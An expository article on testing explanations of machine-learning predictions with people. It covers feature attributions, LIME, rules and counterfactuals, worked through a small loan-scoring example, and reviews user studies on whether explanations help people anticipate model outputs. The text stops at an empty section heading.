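# Testing explanations of machine learning predictions with people: can they anticipate what the model will do?

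## What explanations of predictions are, and what it means to test them with people

A predictive model is a program that takes in facts about a case, called inputs or features, and returns a prediction, called its output. The inputs might be an applicant's income, the words of a film review, or the pixels of a scan. The output is either a number, such as a price or a probability, or a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". In machine learning, developers run a training procedure on past cases with known outcomes instead of writing the model's rules by hand. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match those outcomes as closely as it can. A modern model can have millions of these numbers, and even its developers can learn little from reading them about why one applicant got a loan and another did not.

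*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defined explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that convey how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Researchers call the field explainable AI, or XAI. Most of its methods use a separate procedure that probes a finished model and produces an explanation without changing the model. These explanations are meant to help people understand the model better, and checking whether they do takes an experiment with people. Researchers usually show participants an explanation and then test whether they can anticipate what the model does.

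### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, where income is in thousands and card usage is the percentage of the card limit that the applicant has used:

$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 0.4 \times \text{card usage}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant, with an income of 40 and card usage of 80, scores 20 + 20 − 32 = 8, so the lender refuses. The average applicant, with an income of 60 and usage of 30, scores 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, so the lender approves.

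The refused applicant scores 30 points below average, and a natural explanation divides those 30 points between the two inputs. Income is 20 below average and each unit adds 0.5 to the score, so income accounts for 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10. Card usage is 50 above average and each unit subtracts 0.4, so usage accounts for −0.4 × (80 − 30) = −20. Together they account for the whole gap of −30. An explanation that gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down is called a feature attribution.

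The loan formula is simple enough that nobody needs an explanation of it, but it is a useful example because a reader can check any explanation against the formula itself. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "simulatability" to describe models whose calculations a person can work through step by step in reasonable time, and pointed out that even a linear formula lacks this property if it has enough inputs. Researchers now use the word more loosely, to mean how well a person can predict a model's outputs by any method.

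### Kinds of explanation

The loan attributions are an example of Shapley values, after a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of explanation methods on it called SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the quantity to divide is the difference between this prediction and the average one. For input *i*,

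$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in *S*. In words: reveal the inputs one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when *i* appears, and average over every possible order. With the loan model, revealing income first takes the expected score from 38 to 28, and revealing usage then takes it to 8. The other order runs 38, 18, 8. Income is worth −10 and usage −20 both times, because the formula is linear and the example treats the two inputs as unrelated. (When inputs move together the order starts to matter, and so does the way one fills in the unknown ones.)

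Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with a uniqueness theorem. They require that the attributions add up to the output, that an absent input gets zero, and that an input's attribution never falls when a change in the model makes its contribution larger. Only the Shapley values meet all three requirements. Calculating them exactly requires going through every group of inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each added input, so in practice software approximates them.

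In the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, Christoph Molnar warns that these numbers do not support statements about what would happen if an input changed. The −20 for card usage is a comparison with the average applicant, so someone who sees only that number cannot work out the score at a usage of 50. The numbers also depend on the comparison group. For the same model and refused applicant, they would be −15 for income and −24 for usage if the comparison were with approved applicants who averaged, say, an income of 70 and a usage of 20.

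LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes a different route to an attribution. To explain the verdict on a film review, it deletes words at random to make many variants, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model *g* to the results. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *f(z)* is the complex model's output for a variant, *z′* is a record of which words the variant keeps, and the weight *π* shrinks as the variant gets further from the original review. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short. The user sees a handful of words with weights. What LIME offers is fidelity near one case: the straight line may fit badly a little further away, and nothing in the explanation marks where it stops fitting.

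For images, LIME applies the same idea to patches instead of words, and greys them out rather than deleting them. Other methods score every pixel, for instance by measuring how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The scores are shown as colours laid over the picture, called a heatmap or saliency map.

Rules avoid the problem of the missing boundary. The best-known method, from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, each time choosing the one that best keeps the prediction the same while the program varies everything else. It stops once the prediction stays the same in, typically, 95% of the variants. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one such rule was that the model predicts a bad loan if the FICO credit score is 649 or less. For the refused applicant above, a valid rule would be "if income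 is 40 or less and card usage is above 50, then refuse". This rule always holds, but it gives no information about someone with an income of 45.

An explanation can also consist of similar past cases. A program searches the training data for the cases that the model represents most similarly to the new one and shows them to the user. Lipton gives the example of explaining why a model classified a tumour as malignant by pointing to other tumours that the model represents similarly.

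Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a lender turns down a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. A program finds a counterfactual by searching for the input closest to the real one that produces the desired output. The refused applicant would have reached 20 with card usage of 50%, or with an income of 64 thousand. Which of those is "closer" depends on how many percentage points of card usage are treated as equal to a thousand of income, and the formula doesn't determine this. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

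Last, a language model can supply a self-explanation. When asked why it gave an answer, it writes a reason word by word, just as it wrote the answer. Nothing in this process ensures that the reason matches the computation behind the answer. Lipton notes that people, too, may reach a decision by a process quite separate from the one they use to explain it. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) also lists chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out on the way to its answer, as a kind of explanation.

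### Three levels of evaluation and four tasks

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of whether explanations work into three levels by how close the tests come to real use. Most of the literature still uses this scheme.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts experts to work on the real task: loan officers deciding real files, or doctors making diagnoses. The measure is whether they do the job better, for example by catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding baseline here, namely how much an explanation written by another human being would have helped.
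- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. It costs less and allows larger samples, and it suits general questions such as which format people grasp fastest.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. A program scores the explanation on some formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs it mentions.

Measures that stand in for tests with people need supporting evidence. For example, an explanation's shortness counts in its favor only if someone has shown that shortness helps. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such measures mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

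Once people are involved, there are four things one can ask them to do. The loan model gives an example of each.

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output (forward simulation) | A new applicant has an income of 50 and card usage of 60. Approve or refuse? | Approve, with a score of 21 |
| Predict a change (counterfactual simulation) | The refused applicant cuts card usage from 80 to 60. Does the decision change? | No, the score rises only to 16 |
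| Name the key inputs | Which input did most to pull the refused applicant's score down? | Card usage, at −20 |
| Spot an error | Is the refusal a mistake? | It depends on whether the applicant would have repaid |

Doshi-Velez and Kim named both kinds of simulation. In their version of the counterfactual kind, participants see an input and an output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Asking participants to predict the output of an altered input is a variant of the same test.

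Spotting errors is the only task that scores participants against the correct answer. The other tasks score them against the model's output, so a participant in a forward simulation who gives the sensible decision when the model would give a foolish one gets the question wrong. People can also score well on these tasks without learning anything from the explanation, because the model usually agrees with common sense. A good experiment therefore includes a group that sees no explanation.

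### Faithfulness and understanding

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Researchers can measure it without participants, for example by removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and recording how much the output changes. Understanding is a state of the person, and a faithful explanation may not produce it. A full printout of a neural network's weights is perfectly faithful, but it would not help anyone predict what the network will do.

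Much XAI research nevertheless assumes that more of one brings more of the other. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this by setting the faithfulness of explanations by hand. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI had classified as A or B. The class depended on whether the researchers had planted a bump (A) or a dip (B) among random wiggles of similar size, and a heatmap marked the location of this feature. One group saw a heatmap that marked the feature exactly. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. All participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would get about half right.

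Average accuracy was 69% with the fully correct heatmap, and 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% with heatmaps that were 85%, 70% and 55% correct. The data were too noisy to tell whether the 100% and 85% groups differed. The 70% and 55% groups were not meaningfully different, since almost everyone in them was close to guessing. With the fully correct heatmap, some people did very well and others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 people in that group could say afterwards which feature the AI had used.

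The task was deliberately artificial. The curves had no real-world meaning, so participants could not draw on background knowledge, and the heatmap showed where to look but not whether to expect a bump or a dip. Loan officers reading about income would presumably do better than 69%. But many participants were still guessing even with a perfectly faithful explanation, which is evidence against using faithfulness scores as a substitute for testing explanations with people.

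### How rarely researchers run these tests

The most quoted figure for how often explainable AI (XAI) papers test their explanations with people is 0.7%. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). Working with a professional librarian, the team searched Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints, and found 18,254 XAI papers from the past decade. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose wording suggested an evaluation with people. Three readers scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found one in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. Ashley Suh had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

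The second search is the weak point. It covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one of these words: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. Neither "user study" nor "participants" meets that requirement. The abstract by Baer and colleagues, written after the count, mentions a user study with 200 people, and the search would have missed it. It would also have missed any paper that describes its experiment only in the body. Nobody read the roughly 18,000 papers that the second search left out, so 128 is a minimum.

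Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. Other counts suggest that the error may be at least that large. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It found that 11% claimed a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. On a sample of 25 answers, the model agreed with the researchers 88% of the time. At one conference on computer vision and one on language processing, the share with user studies was 19 to 20%. Something like one paper in ten is a fairer estimate for mainstream machine learning than one in 140, though still low for a field concerned with what people understand.

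Not every human study sets people a task. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128 studies, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, and that 13 studies did not report how many people took part. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that the wider literature also relies heavily on questionnaires about satisfaction, trust and confidence. Such ratings are a poor guide to understanding. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct, and people outside a laboratory cannot know whether an explanation is fully correct.

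## Predicting the model's output for a new case

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Forward simulation tests this by asking participants to guess the model's output for cases they have not seen.

### How the test works

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether feature attributions help people predict the loan model from the previous section. In the learning phase, every participant studies the same past applicants, each with an income, a card usage and the model's decision. A random half of the participants also see attributions, such as the −10 and −20 for the refused applicant. In the test phase everyone gets the same new applicants, this time without decisions, and guesses. Each person's score is the share of guesses that match the model:

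$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i = f(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here *f(xᵢ)* is the model's output for test case *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the participant's guess, and the bracket counts as 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The explanations have helped if the group that saw them scores higher on average. (For a model whose output is a number, such as the price of an apartment, researchers measure how far off the guesses are.)

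Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare predicting a model's output to predicting the decisions of a graduate admissions committee. An applicant could read last year's files and decisions to try to infer what the committee wants. If the committee also gave reasons, their value would be measured by how much they improved the applicant's predictions about new files. Saying that there were too many applications would have no value, because it fits every rejection equally well.

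The group without explanations matters because people can often predict the model's output without them. Some learn from the examples alone. After seeing ten applicants, most people will have noticed that the model tends to refuse those with high card usage. People can also use common sense to predict what an accurate model will do, so researchers often pick test cases on which the model is right only half of the time. In a task with two classes, a participant who always gives the true answer then scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

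The learning phase also has to be long enough for people to learn something. Pruthi and colleagues note that participants in an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal studied only 16 or 32 examples, and that many of the differences between explanation methods were too small to tell from noise.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

If participants can see an explanation of each test case, they may be able to work out the model's output from the explanation alone. For example, suppose a new loan applicant has an income of 50 and card usage of 60, with Shapley values of −5 for income and −12 for usage. A participant who knows that the average score is 38 and the pass mark is 20 can add the three numbers, get 21 and correctly answer "approve". The same method works for every applicant, because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.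 But the participant has learned nothing about how the model treats income or card usage. A counterfactual explanation makes the output even easier to infer, because "You would have got the loan with a card usage of 50%" can only describe an applicant the model refused.

Researchers call it leakage when an explanation reveals the model's output without explaining it. Pruthi and colleagues give an extreme case, a text explanation that highlights the first word whenever the output is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1. Anyone who noticed the pattern would predict every output correctly, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

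Honest explanations also leak the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measured how often a language model could work out the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. It could do so for about 85% of the explanations people had written for one collection of language tasks, and about 97% for another. The paper doesn't treat this as a fault, and a good reason does usually point to its conclusion. To correct for leakage, the scoring separates the cases where the explanation leaks from those where it doesn't, then takes the plain average of the improvement in the two groups. An explanation method that helps only in the leaking cases therefore gets credit for half of its improvement there, however common those cases are.

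Experiments with people mostly use simpler remedies. Some hide the explanations during the test, so participants have to apply what they learned earlier. Others show an explanation that doesn't reveal the output. For example, Baer and colleagues used a heatmap that showed where the bump or dip was but not which of the two it was, so participants had to look at the curve underneath.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) shows that the two remedies measure slightly different things. In its experiment, 340 participants predicted a neural network's output for wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. One group had a small decision tree, another had a table giving a weight for each attribute, and a third had a mixture of the two. The trees and weights described the network as a whole and agreed with it on 90% of the cases. Participants had to trace the branches or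 do the sums themselves. On some trials they could see the explanation on the screen, and on others they had to rely on memory.

People with rules scored 78.7% on mushrooms when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they couldn't. On wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people with weights, who scored 72.3% on wine from memory, better than the rules group. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, while weights are easier to absorb. That seems right for wine. On mushrooms, the weights group reached only 65.6% even with the weights visible, so they may have learned little from them to forget. The experiment had no control group without explanations, and participants learned the network's prediction after every trial, so some of the 63.9% probably comes from that feedback.

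Anyone who correctly traces a visible decision tree gets the answer. The same tree works for any mushroom, including ones the participant has not yet seen, whereas attributions can be summed only after someone has run the model on that case. A test with the tree on screen measures whether people can use a description of the model, while a test with the tree hidden measures whether they have learned one.

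Explanations shown only in the learning phase can still reveal what the classes mean. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of people and replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They then tried an "explanation" that only named the predicted class, for instance by linking Class_0 to the word "surgeon" in the learning phase. It beat all the real concept-based explanations they compared it with, even though no explanation appeared in the test phase. Once a language model has the link between Class_0 and "surgeon", it can sort new biographies by common sense. A person could do the same, so experiments with disguised labels need this kind of empty explanation as a comparison.

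### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a standard design. It tested six methods that produce heatmaps for image classifiers, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant did one of three tasks, in one of eight groups. Six groups each saw heatmaps from one of the methods, one saw no heatmaps, and one saw heatmaps unrelated to the model.

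Participants first practised on pictures of cats and took a quiz on the instructions. In each of three rounds, they then studied five pictures with the model's outputs, plus heatmaps in the groups that had them, and guessed the model's output for seven new pictures. The new pictures had no heatmaps, although Baer and colleagues describe these participants as predicting from the explanations. The five studied examples remained available on the page so that the test would not depend on memory. Each round also included an extra test picture that repeated a studied example, and anyone who got it wrong was excluded. After all the screening, about 240 people remained per task, or 30 per group.

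The score is called Utility. After *K* studied examples it is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Utility is the accuracy of people who studied the examples with explanations, divided by the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without them. A Utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall figure combines the three rounds and is close to their average.

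The irrelevant heatmaps came from an older formula that predicts which parts of a picture catch the eye. Colin and colleagues included them because a colourful overlay might make people concentrate harder regardless of what it marks. If so, the irrelevant heatmaps would raise scores too.

In the first task, the model classified pictures of huskies and wolves, but it had learned from its training pictures to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families. The families can't be told apart by leaf shape, even on careful inspection, but they differ in fine details such as the veins and the edge. The third task used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. A well-known image classifier often confuses these two species. In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong on half of the pictures. The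 accuracies below are averages over the three rounds.

| Task | No heatmap | Irrelevant heatmap | Best method | Best Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% | 1.00 |

The gain from heatmaps was large on huskies and wolves. Three methods helped people do better than the group without heatmaps by more than chance would explain. The best was Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse, blurry heatmap from the last layers of the network. Three methods also helped by more than chance would explain on leaves, but none did on foxes, where people using five of the six methods scored slightly below the group without heatmaps.

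Utility is a ratio, so the tasks are harder to compare than they appear in the table. With perfect scores, people who start at 75% would reach a Utility of only 1.33, while people who start at 62% would reach 1.62. The best heatmaps added about 21 percentage points on the dogs and 10 on the leaves.

The irrelevant heatmaps, used as a control, gave little or no improvement, so the gains on the first two tasks came from what the real heatmaps marked. The data are too limited to support Colin and colleagues' further suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, with Utilities of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 and 30 people per group.

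No method was best on every task. The simplest, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the output, tied for worst on the dogs and for best on the leaves. Colin and colleagues think the reason is scale. Its speckled maps are hard to read when the model relies on a whole background but work well when it relies on fine details such as leaf veins. Grad-CAM's blurry patches are better at showing backgrounds than veins.

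Colin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the foxes. A heatmap shows people where to look, which is enough if they can recognise something there, such as snow. If it marks an ear, people still don't know whether the model uses the ear's width, its tip or its colour. To test this explanation, they cut out the regions that the heatmaps marked for each of the two classes and had a program rate how similar the regions looked. Heatmaps tended to help less when the regions were more alike, and the foxes had high similarity ratings under every method. The explanation is plausible, but similarity can't be the only factor, because one method had a higher rating on the leaves (0.411) than on the foxes (0.388) and still helped people with the leaves.

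### Whether faithfulness scores predict understanding

Colin and colleagues found that the most common measure of an explanation's faithfulness, called Deletion, didn't predict which methods helped people anticipate the model's output. Deletion removes a heatmap's top-ranked pixels first and treats a steep fall in the model's confidence as a sign that the heatmap is faithful. If anything, methods with higher scores were slightly less helpful, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Two other faithfulness measures did no better, which suggests that developers can't use these scores in place of tests with people.

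This comparison covers only six methods on three tasks, and the methods also differ in how coarse, noisy and cluttered their heatmaps look. Any of these differences could hide a real benefit of faithfulness. The faithfulness scores are also unreliable, because two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

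Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by controlling how faithful the heatmaps were while keeping them otherwise similar in appearance. Average accuracy fell from 69% with fully correct heatmaps to 52.5% with the worst ones, barely above guessing. Before collecting data, they had decided that a drop of 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20, would be large enough to matter.

When the explanations went from 85% to 70% correct, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, more than chance would explain. Between 100% and 85%, the estimated fall was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so the small loss of faithfulness may have lowered accuracy substantially or not at all. Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the data rule out a fall as large as 10.

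So faithfulness matters to people, at least when it drops a lot. The experiment can't show whether the last 15% is worth having, which is what developers need to know when they choose between two decent methods. It also had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the worst heatmaps misled people or were merely useless.

Individual scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Fewer participants scored this high as the heatmaps got worse, and in the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody did. It looks as though people either worked out the rule or didn't, and poor heatmaps reduced the number who did.

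Participants afterwards described the pattern they thought the AI had used, and those who had predicted its output well didn't always name the right one. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the bumps and dips, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 said they had found no pattern or talked only about the heatmap. Guessing doesn't explain their scores, since someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts. Perhaps some had learned to recognize the shapes without being able to describe them, and one-line answers about unfamiliar curves are also hard to grade. Conversely, of the 17 people who named the right pattern with 85% correct heatmaps, 9 scored below 80%. Stating a model's rule and predicting its output are therefore separate tests, and people can pass one without passing the other.

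Across the four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the curve. The format itself may have caused their trouble.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. Those shown 70% or 55% correct heatmaps scored barely above chance, yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Ratings tracked accuracy only in this last group, where the correlations were modest (0.28 to 0.43) and seemed to come mostly from the high scorers. Among the 28 people in the group who scored below 80%, ratings were almost unrelated to performance, although the small sample makes this a rough estimate. Fewer than 35% of those shown fully correct heatmaps thought the explanations seemed complete.

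A small pilot in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) at first seems to support faithfulness more strongly. It tested a new bird classifier whose explanations are faithful by design. The classifier scores each part of the bird separately and adds up the scores to make its prediction. The pilot compared its explanations with three other kinds, using 33 participants. For each photograph, participants saw four unnamed explanations, one for each of four candidate species, and picked one. Their pick matched the model's prediction 51.5% of the time with the new classifier, compared with 46.5%, 38.4% and 33.3% for the others. Random picking would give 25%.

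The result is weaker than it looks because the instructions asked participants to pick the bird's true species, not to predict the model's output. The researchers counted afterwards how often the participants' picks matched the model's. The ranking of the other methods also did not follow faithfulness. Explanations from the classifier that scored 33.3% predicted the effect of removing a part of the picture better than explanations from the one that scored 46.5%. The team says a larger study is under way.

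### What people already know

So far, the heatmaps that helped most were those that marked something people could recognise. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a formal argument. They distinguish three things a person might want to know about a case: the true answer, the model's output, and whether the model has made an error. They then ask which of these an explanation can help with if the person has no relevant knowledge, or "intuitions", of their own.

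An explanation can help people predict a model's output because it comes from the model and carries information about what the model does. In principle, anyone can use that information. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanations keep highlighting the word "basketball" when the model outputs "sports", the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with that output.

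It can't help with the true answer or with errors once the person has seen the model's output. A standard explanation is a function of the model and the input and of nothing else. In the notation of probability, where *E* is the explanation, *Y* the true answer, *X* the input and *g* the model,

$$E \perp Y \mid X, g$$

which means that for a given model and input, the explanation carries no further information about the truth. The alien has no way of knowing whether basketball really is a sport, so its best policy is to accept whatever the model says. People can do better because they can compare the explanation with what they know. A loan officer who sees that a model refused someone because of their star sign doesn't need to be told that something is wrong.

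Chen and colleagues conclude that human intuitions are necessary, but their theorem applies only to judging the truth and catching the model's errors. Explanations can help people with forward simulation, which is predicting the model's output, even without those intuitions. For errors, the argument holds most clearly when the model gives only its decision. If an explanation shows that an applicant scored 21 against a pass mark of 20, a reader who knows nothing about lending can still tell that the decision was close and therefore more likely to be a mistake.

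The theorem about the model's output concerns what an ideal reasoner could learn. Baer and colleagues tested people who had about as little relevant prior knowledge as participants can have, since nobody has intuitions about random wiggles. With perfect explanations and 20 practice rounds, 23 of the 51 participants learned to predict the model well, so learning without prior knowledge is evidently possible but hard.

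Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, which illustrates the role of intuitions but doesn't test the theorems. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 from the person's age and education. They saw a model's prediction and which of the two facts had mattered more to it. Some participants saw the facts' real names, while others saw only "feature A" and "feature B". Participants agreed with the model 71% of the time when the names were hidden and 54% of the time when they were shown. The second figure is close to half because the researchers had made half of the predictions contradict common sense.

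One group of 70 people believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. When the model made the prediction they would have made and the explanation pointed to education, they agreed 91% of the time. When the prediction was the same but the explanation pointed to age, which in these cases fitted the prediction badly, they agreed 84% of the time. Only the explanation had changed, so people were checking it against their beliefs. The effect was modest, and whether the prediction made sense to them mattered far more. When it didn't, agreement dropped to between 22% and 25%.

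In tests with images and text, people usually know the right answer already, because human judgement supplied the correct labels. They can predict a good model by doing the task themselves, so explanations can add little unless the researchers include plenty of the model's errors. Pruthi and colleagues also suspect that preconceptions make people worse at predicting a model when it departs from the true answer in only a few cases.

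People also fill in what an explanation leaves out. When a heatmap highlights a snowy background, the viewer has to recognize the snow and infer a rule that applies to the next picture. Much of the 21-point gain on huskies and wolves therefore depends on the viewers. It would be a mistake to assume Grad-CAM would produce the same gain on X-rays or columns of figures, where a lay person may have no word for what the heatmap marks. Researchers could estimate the viewer's contribution by running the same test twice, once with the real names of the inputs and once with disguised names, as Chen and colleagues did for agreement with the model.

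## Predicting how the output changes when an input changes

A refused applicant often wants to know how a change to the application would have affected the decision. Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can answer such questions by showing them a model's output for one case and asking them to predict its output for an edited version. This skill matters for recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something within their control.

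The task requires a more detailed understanding of the model than forward simulation does. Someone who has noticed only that the loan model tends to refuse people with high card usage will predict its decision correctly for many new applicants, but can't tell from this whether a cut in usage from 80% to 60% is enough to change the decision. For that, a person has to know whether card usage raises or lowers the score, by how much, and how far the applicant is from the pass mark.

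The format does have one advantage. Participants already know the output for the original case, so an explanation of it can stay on the screen without leaking the answer. (The exception is a counterfactual explanation that happens to describe the very edit in the question.)

### Two what-ifs for the refused applicant

The refused applicant has an income of 40 and card usage of 80, which gives a score of 8 against a pass mark of 20. If they cut their usage to 45, the lender approves:

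$$20 + 0.5 \times 40 - 0.4 \times 45 = 22$$

If they raise their income to 60 instead, the lender still refuses:

$$20 + 0.5 \times 60 - 0.4 \times 80 = 18$$

A reader who sees only the attributions, −10 for income and −20 for card usage, and not the formula can tell that both inputs hold the score below average and that usage accounts for twice as much of the gap as income. But the reader can't even tell from these numbers which way to change each input to raise the score. Both are negative, yet income has to go up and usage has to go down. Most people would get the directions right, but only because they know something about lending.

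A reader who also knows the score, the pass mark and the average income of 60 could reason that at an income of 60 the −10 would disappear, leaving a score of 18. That is correct for the loan model, where income adds the same amount whatever the card usage. It could be wrong for a model in which the effect of income depends on card usage.

Answering the question about card usage requires a further assumption, that each point of usage lowers the score by the same amount. The applicant is 50 points above the average usage of 30% and loses 20 points of score for it, or 0.4 per point. Cutting usage by 35 points, to 45%, should then add 14 to the score, bringing it to 22. But a second lender's model could have the same attributions for this applicant and respond differently to the cut. Suppose it deducts a flat 32 points from anyone with usage above 40% and nothing from anyone else. If three in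 eight applicants are above 40%, the average deduction is 12, the same as at the first lender, and this applicant's attributions are still −10 and −20. Cutting usage to 45% would then leave the score at 8.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gives this kind of task to a language model, which has to predict from SHAP values whether an edit will raise the output, lower it or hardly change it. One step in the model's instructions is to consider how the SHAP contribution might change, which the values don't show.

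### What people infer anyway

People tend to answer what-if questions from attributions even when the attributions don't contain the answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit from six inputs. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Four used the sign and size of an input's SHAP value to predict what would happen if that input rose. One reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should increase them. In the loan example, this would mean running up more debt on the card.

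In the online experiment that followed, 54 of the 316 participants saw a SHAP chart with only a brief note about what it showed. They answered ten questions about two new applicants and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Six of the questions couldn't be answered from the chart, such as whether the score would rise if a certain input rose. They recognised only 28.7% of these as unanswerable, although they got 67.6% of the answerable ones right.

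The scoring treats every definite answer to an unanswerable question as a mistake, even if it is true of the model. For example, a person who said that paying more bills on time would raise the score may well have been right. So the 28.7% measures how readily people read too much into the chart, and their predictions could be considerably better than that.

Another kind of chart, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, shows how the output changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. All nine interviewees read it correctly when answering what-if questions about a single input. They also all tried to use it to tell which inputs had mattered most to the current score, which it doesn't show. Giving the interviewees several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably correct such mistakes, since many stuck with the one they found most intuitive.

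A chatbot did help participants recognise questions that couldn't be answered from the SHAP chart. When it explained why the chart lacked the answer, they later recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions without its help. The figure was 65.7% when the chatbot also produced a chart that contained the answer. Some of this gain probably came from the instructions, which told chatbot users to look for what the chart could and couldn't show. But their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, to about 80%, so they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" everywhere.

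Another option is to show people the slopes themselves, like the 0.5 and −0.4 in the loan formula. Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed their participants weights of this kind, and in interviews some people used them to work backwards. In the loan example, the refused applicant's score has to rise by 12. Dividing 12 by 0.4 gives 30, so card usage would have to fall by 30, to 50.

In the main experiment, participants had to change one attribute of a wine or mushroom so that the neural network's output flipped. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a decision tree. On mushrooms, there was no clear difference. The wine figures aren't comparable with the forward results, where guessing gives 50%, but 26.8% is low for people who could predict the network's output for a new wine 64 to 75% of the time.

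The explanations were probably part of the problem. The tree agreed with the network on most cases, but someone who moves an attribute just past the tree's threshold ends up where the two are most likely to disagree. People shown trees made smaller changes than other participants. When the researchers simulated participants with a model of human reasoning, larger changes flipped the network's output more often. An explanation can therefore be accurate for ordinary cases and still mislead people about how changing an input would affect the output.

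### Hase and Bansal's before-and-after tests

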